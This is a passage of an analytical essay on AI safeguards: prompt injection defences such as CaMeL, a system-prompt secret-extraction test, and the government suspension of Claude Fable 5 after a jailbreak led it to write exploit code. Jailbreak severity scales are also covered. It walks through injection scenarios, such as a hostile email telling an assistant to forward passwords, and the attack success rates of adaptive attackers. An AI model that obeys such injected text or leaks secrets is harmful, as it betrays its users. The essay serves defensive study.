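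In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues describe a possible solution. During training, they steer what the model learns from flagged text into a separate group of parameters, which the developer can later delete. One training run could then in principle produce a complete model for vetted biologists and a public one without those parameters. They tested the method on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, so it is far from ready for use in a product.

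Filtering suits biological weapons because much of the dangerous knowledge is in a relatively small body of specialised text that most people never need. To find a flaw in software, however, a model has to work out what the code does and where it could go wrong, and it needs the same ability to write good code or repair bad code. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. No filter could have removed those flaws from the training text, because nobody had written about them. Developers could leave out collections of ready-made attack code to slow some attackers down, but a model that couldn't find flaws would also be bad at programming.

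### Separating instructions from data

Separating the user's instructions from other people's text would protect users from prompt injections in web pages and emails. It would not prevent jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is meant to follow.

Older software also mixed commands with other people's text. Many websites build a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types part of a command, the database may carry it out. This attack, called SQL injection, led to years of break-ins. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so the database does not treat the text as a command.

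In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, which advises British organisations on cyber security, argued that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but nothing built into the model enforces that distinction. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar argument.

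David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner should assume that an injection will sometimes work and limit the damage it can do. One of his rules is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers shouldn't be able to delete files, because its owner wouldn't let a stranger delete them. He says a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

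He also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. Later evidence supports him. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive attackers defeated the defences of web-browsing AI systems about 92% of the time on average.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, put the separation outside the model. Their system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two language models supervised by an ordinary program. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Priya the file she asked for in her last email."

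1. The first model sees only the user's request and never the email. It writes a short program: fetch Priya's last email, find the name of the file she wants, open that file, and send it to the address for Priya in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs to know what the email says, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model can read but has no tools, so it can't send, delete or open anything. It returns only the name of a file.
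4. The interpreter attaches a label to every piece of information, recording where it came from and who may see it. The file name gets a label showing that it came from Priya's email.
5. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that somebody wrote in advance. One rule might be that a file can go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the action breaks a rule, the interpreter stops it or asks the user.

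Suppose a criminal has taken over Priya's email account and hidden in the message an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Even if the instruction fools the second model, that model has no way to forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. A cleverer attacker might get the second model to return the name of a confidential salary list instead of the report. The program would then try to send the list, but the interpreter would block this because Priya has no permission to read it.

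As long as the interpreter works and the rules are right, text in the email can't add a step to the program or send information where the rules forbid it, however the attacker words it and however many times they try. This guarantee holds because the part that enforces the rules isn't a language model and doesn't have to recognise the attack. Few other defences for language models offer this kind of guarantee.

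CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for AI assistants, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, so it costs more to run. It has particular trouble when the right plan depends on something the first model isn't allowed to read. If the user says "do whatever is on my to-do list", the first model can't write the program without reading the list, but reading it would let anyone who can edit the list give the model instructions.

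Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for permission, and users who see the same question 30 times a day soon stop reading it. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that what the user reads is true. A hostile email could still make the second model produce a false summary, since a summary sends nothing and breaks no rule.

### Checking the answer in ordinary code

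*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found that a much simpler measure, which also relies on conventional software, worked remarkably well. Developers often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and some unwisely include passwords in it. The researchers put three invented secrets in a system prompt and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, adapting to the model's replies. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off so that the test measured only the added defences.

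| Defence | Attempts before nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | About 390 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | About 490 |
| Marking the user's text as data | About 840 |
| Telling the model that its own instructions outrank the user's | About 2,470 |
| Repeating the security rules before and after the other instructions | About 2,770 |
| Checking the answer for the secrets before the user sees it | No leak found |

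The order of the first five could be largely due to luck, since each figure comes from one campaign. The more useful result is that a short test would have been misleading, because after 250 attempts the defence at 2,770 had leaked nothing worse than a fragment of its instructions. Combining all the defences except the answer check also helped. Only 23 of 5,000 attempts then leaked anything, and none leaked a secret.

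The researchers ran the answer check three times by itself and three times with the other defences, and found no leaks. They report 15,000 attempts in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its tools in the paper. But the main point doesn't depend on trusting them, because the check compares the answer with a short list of secrets, and persuasion can't change how a computer compares two strings of letters.

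The perfect score is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, though, because the test and the check detected leaks in almost the same way, by searching for exact matches with the secret text. If the model had spelled a password backwards or described it in words, the check would have let the answer through and the test would have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check that judges meaning. Their simpler advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt, because a model can't reveal a password it was never given.

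A shorter comparison covered three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets together within 100 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only after about 3,000. But each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker.

A check of this kind works when the developer knows exactly what to block. The publisher of detective novels could block every answer that contains the murderer's name, whatever the customer had asked. The check would miss "the victim's brother-in-law", but the publisher could add that phrase, and the list for one novel would stay fairly short. Nobody can write such a list for harmful advice. Correct instructions for making a poison can be worded in countless ways, in any language, and they share most of their words with a chemistry lesson.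 To catch them, the platform has to assess what an answer means, which in practice requires another classifier, and an attacker can probe that classifier just as they probe the model.

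## Should one jailbreak be enough to withdraw a model?

None of these changes would stop every jailbreak of a general-purpose model, so somebody has to decide how to respond when one is found. In June 2026, a US government decision cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

### The suspension and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

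Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

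On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. CyberScoop described this as an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

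### What each side said

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak when it suspended the models. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasoning therefore comes from Anthropic, which disagreed with it.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several could find them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

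These tests show that the results in the report were unremarkable. They don't show what the same method would have produced on software with flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which is what a national security official would most want to know. Anthropic says the method didn't expose abilities unique to its Mythos models, but the comparison it described covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found.

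Anthropic's account also changed. On June 12 it described a few minor flaws that people already knew about, and called the order a misunderstanding. It first mentioned the exploit code on June 30, when it said the jailbreak had only reached into the safety margin. But in July Anthropic published a list of cyber activities that includes exploit development among the high-risk ones Fable 5's classifiers should block. The best argument for calling the jailbreak minor is that the code gave nobody a new ability, but that doesn't show that the guardrail worked as intended.

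Outside confirmation is limited. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the government that imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but this is still Anthropic's summary of its view. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security practitioner, credits CAISI with verifying how well the new classifier blocks Amazon's method, which Anthropic's post doesn't claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats the comparison with weaker models, but cites Anthropic as its source.

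A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed publicly to have jailbroken Fable 5. This appears to be the claim SecurityWeek covered, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Resilient Cyber calls the jailbreak "alleged".

### What a minor jailbreak reveals

There is a reasonable case for withdrawing a model after any jailbreak, because the government can end a suspension when it learns more but can't undo an attack. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users away from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release. If somebody gets past them within three days, nobody can know at first how much else the same method will unlock. Other people may also have found the method and kept quiet.

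Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a single narrow finding. The company benefits from that conclusion, but evidence from elsewhere supports its premise. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after taking measures against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found.

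How much a minor jailbreak reveals depends on how often testers find one in a well-protected model. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model's safeguards have a serious weakness. Testers find a minor jailbreak within days in 95% of models with such a weakness and in 80% of models without one. (All these figures are invented.) When they find one, the chance of a serious weakness rises to

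0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80)

or about 12%. If testers found minor jailbreaks in only 10% of the well-protected models, the same discovery would raise the chance to 51%. Given AISI's record, minor jailbreaks are presumably common, and the 12% case is probably closer to the truth.

If a suspension costs users and the company $10 million a day, it is worthwhile at 12% only if a serious weakness would do more than about $86 million of damage a day. At 51%, the threshold is about $19 million. Only damage that the suspension would prevent counts, and that may be very little if attackers can do the same thing with another model.

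This makes a short suspension easier to defend than a long one. In the first few days, officials may not know how far a jailbreak goes, and they can run tests to find out. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws, and checking that claim shouldn't have taken long. The controls lasted another 18 days, during which Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence and Anthropic trained the new classifier.

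Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wants that power to come from a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. This complaint about process is stronger than its claim that the government misunderstood the jailbreak. The government may have had good reasons that it couldn't publish, but a developer can't correct a fault, or show that it is harmless, if the order doesn't identify the fault.

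### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops that method in over 99% of cases. An automated search could still succeed quickly if 1% of attempts worked, but Anthropic says the answers that get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this method, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks methods that nobody has reported.

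In exchange, users got more false positives when coding, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Security workers had already complained that the safeguards interfered with defensive work and research. Resilient Cyber's article reports that when its writer used Fable 5 to look for recent papers on jailbreaks, the classifier sent the request to Opus 4.8.

Requests blocked by the new classifier also go to Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same exploit code. A user can still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, unless Opus 4.8's own guardrails block the request.

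If severity matters most, this isn't a serious problem, because the results weren't dangerous. But by that standard, the new classifier added false positives while offering little protection. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution, in case the method would also have worked on harder targets. If every bypass counts as a failure, the fix only moved the failure to another model.

### Measuring severity

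After the suspension, Anthropic argued that governments and developers needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, and published a draft in July. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
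- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it works for. A method that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores 0.

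The four scores add up to a provisional level. Anthropic can raise it if the scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example can be scored on these axes at two dates. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model find that flaw and nothing else, works on the first try, and is known only to a trusted researcher. Anthropic's rules give these results:

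| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because no other tool finds the flaw | 0, because every scanner finds it |
| Breadth | 0, because the method works on only one flaw | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because it works on the first try | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0, because the researcher has kept it secret | Not needed |
| Level | The sum, which Anthropic can then raise | CJS-0 |

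The two zeros in the 2021 column would keep the rating of a very dangerous discovery low. Anthropic allows for this, since its listed reasons for raising a level include a new critical flaw in widely used software, even one found by a narrow or unreliable method.

Going by Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would presumably be rated CJS-0, because every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The capability gain would be zero, so the other three axes wouldn't matter.

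The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the site had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The framework measures severity by capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each of the four is scored from 0 to 3, and the total gives a rating from low to critical.

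A jailbreak gets the Forum's top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It gets the top score for scope if the same method works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Capability gain matters most, and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores 0 for capability gain if criminals can already buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum stresses that developers shouldn't ignore such a jailbreak, but expects them to handle it under their ordinary policies.

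This version is still a trial. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and invited comments until December 21. The Forum advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

Both schemes resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that organisations relied far too heavily on CVSS scores. For years, US federal agencies used them to set repair deadlines, although the basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The government has since replaced that approach with one that includes such factors.

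Jailbreak ratings could cause the same trouble, because none of the four axes directly measures what the model has access to. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot may only be embarrassing, but the same method could be disastrous on a model that controls a company's servers.

The ratings also don't determine when to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Those could include adding a new classifier while the model stays online. A government that wanted a clear rule would have to set the severity level at which withdrawal is required and the deadline for a fix that would avoid it.

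### Developers grading themselves

A severity scale bases the decision to withdraw a model on a judgement of how much a jailbreak matters, rather than on the simple fact that somebody got past the guardrails. The developer will often make that judgement first, and a low rating saves it money and embarrassment. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models, concluded that the jailbreak was minor, and then proposed a scale on which the jailbreak would probably get the lowest rating. This doesn't make the comparison wrong, but outsiders have good reason to want somebody else to repeat it.

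Anthropic can't lower a provisional level, but the developer can still get the lowest rating from the start by arguing that other tools offer the same capability. That claim is technical, and outsiders can check it only if they have the details of the jailbreak.

Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws. This programme partly provides the reporting channel that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, but it covers only one model and one kind of misuse.

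Resilient Cyber would rather have an established security organisation run the scale, and thinks the most natural choice is OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Other founding members include staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and people from NIST and other government agencies. The companies would therefore have less control over the scale but would still help write its rules.

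*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, through NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The proposal grades models rather than individual jailbreaks, but the examiners could also check a developer's claim that other tools offer the same abilities.

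An independent judge also needs to explain its decisions. The government that suspended Fable 5 was independent of Anthropic, but its order gave the company nothing specific to answer. A published rating from examiners who had seen both Amazon's report and the results from other models would have been much easier to trust, whatever the rating was.

### When one weak platform excuses the rest

Measuring a jailbreak against the tools already available can also hide the harm that several models cause together. Suppose four platforms run equally capable models, and attackers would carry out 10 successful attacks a year with none of them but 100 if they could jailbreak at least one. If attackers can jailbreak all four, fixing only one prevents no attacks. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that jailbreaking its model gives attackers no added capability, although the four models together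 add 90 attacks a year.

A real developer with a broken guardrail could make the same excuse by pointing to FAR.AI's $58 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. The excuse would be valid only for tasks that Grok can also do.

Part of the answer is to compare the jailbroken model only with what other platforms provide without a jailbreak. In the example, each of the four developers would then be held responsible for all 90 attacks. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would hold under this test if its account is right, because the company said other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's report "without requiring a bypass". The Forum's baseline seems looser, since Tom's Hardware reports that it includes black-market services and models with fewer safeguards.

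Open-weight models would have to be an exception. Their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so anything an attacker can get from one is permanently available, even if the attacker has to remove its refusal training first.

A platform with almost no safeguards would still lower the baseline for everyone, because its model would give dangerous help openly. A fixed minimum avoids this problem, and FAR.AI announced one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The standard defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand, however badly its rivals do. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fall short of such a standard even if every jailbreak of them rated zero for capability gain.

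Governments may need both kinds of measure. Comparing a model with other available tools correctly shows that withdrawing it will do little to stop attackers if they can get the same help elsewhere today. But a developer can't use that comparison to excuse leaving a known weakness open, because if every developer reasoned that way, none would fix it.
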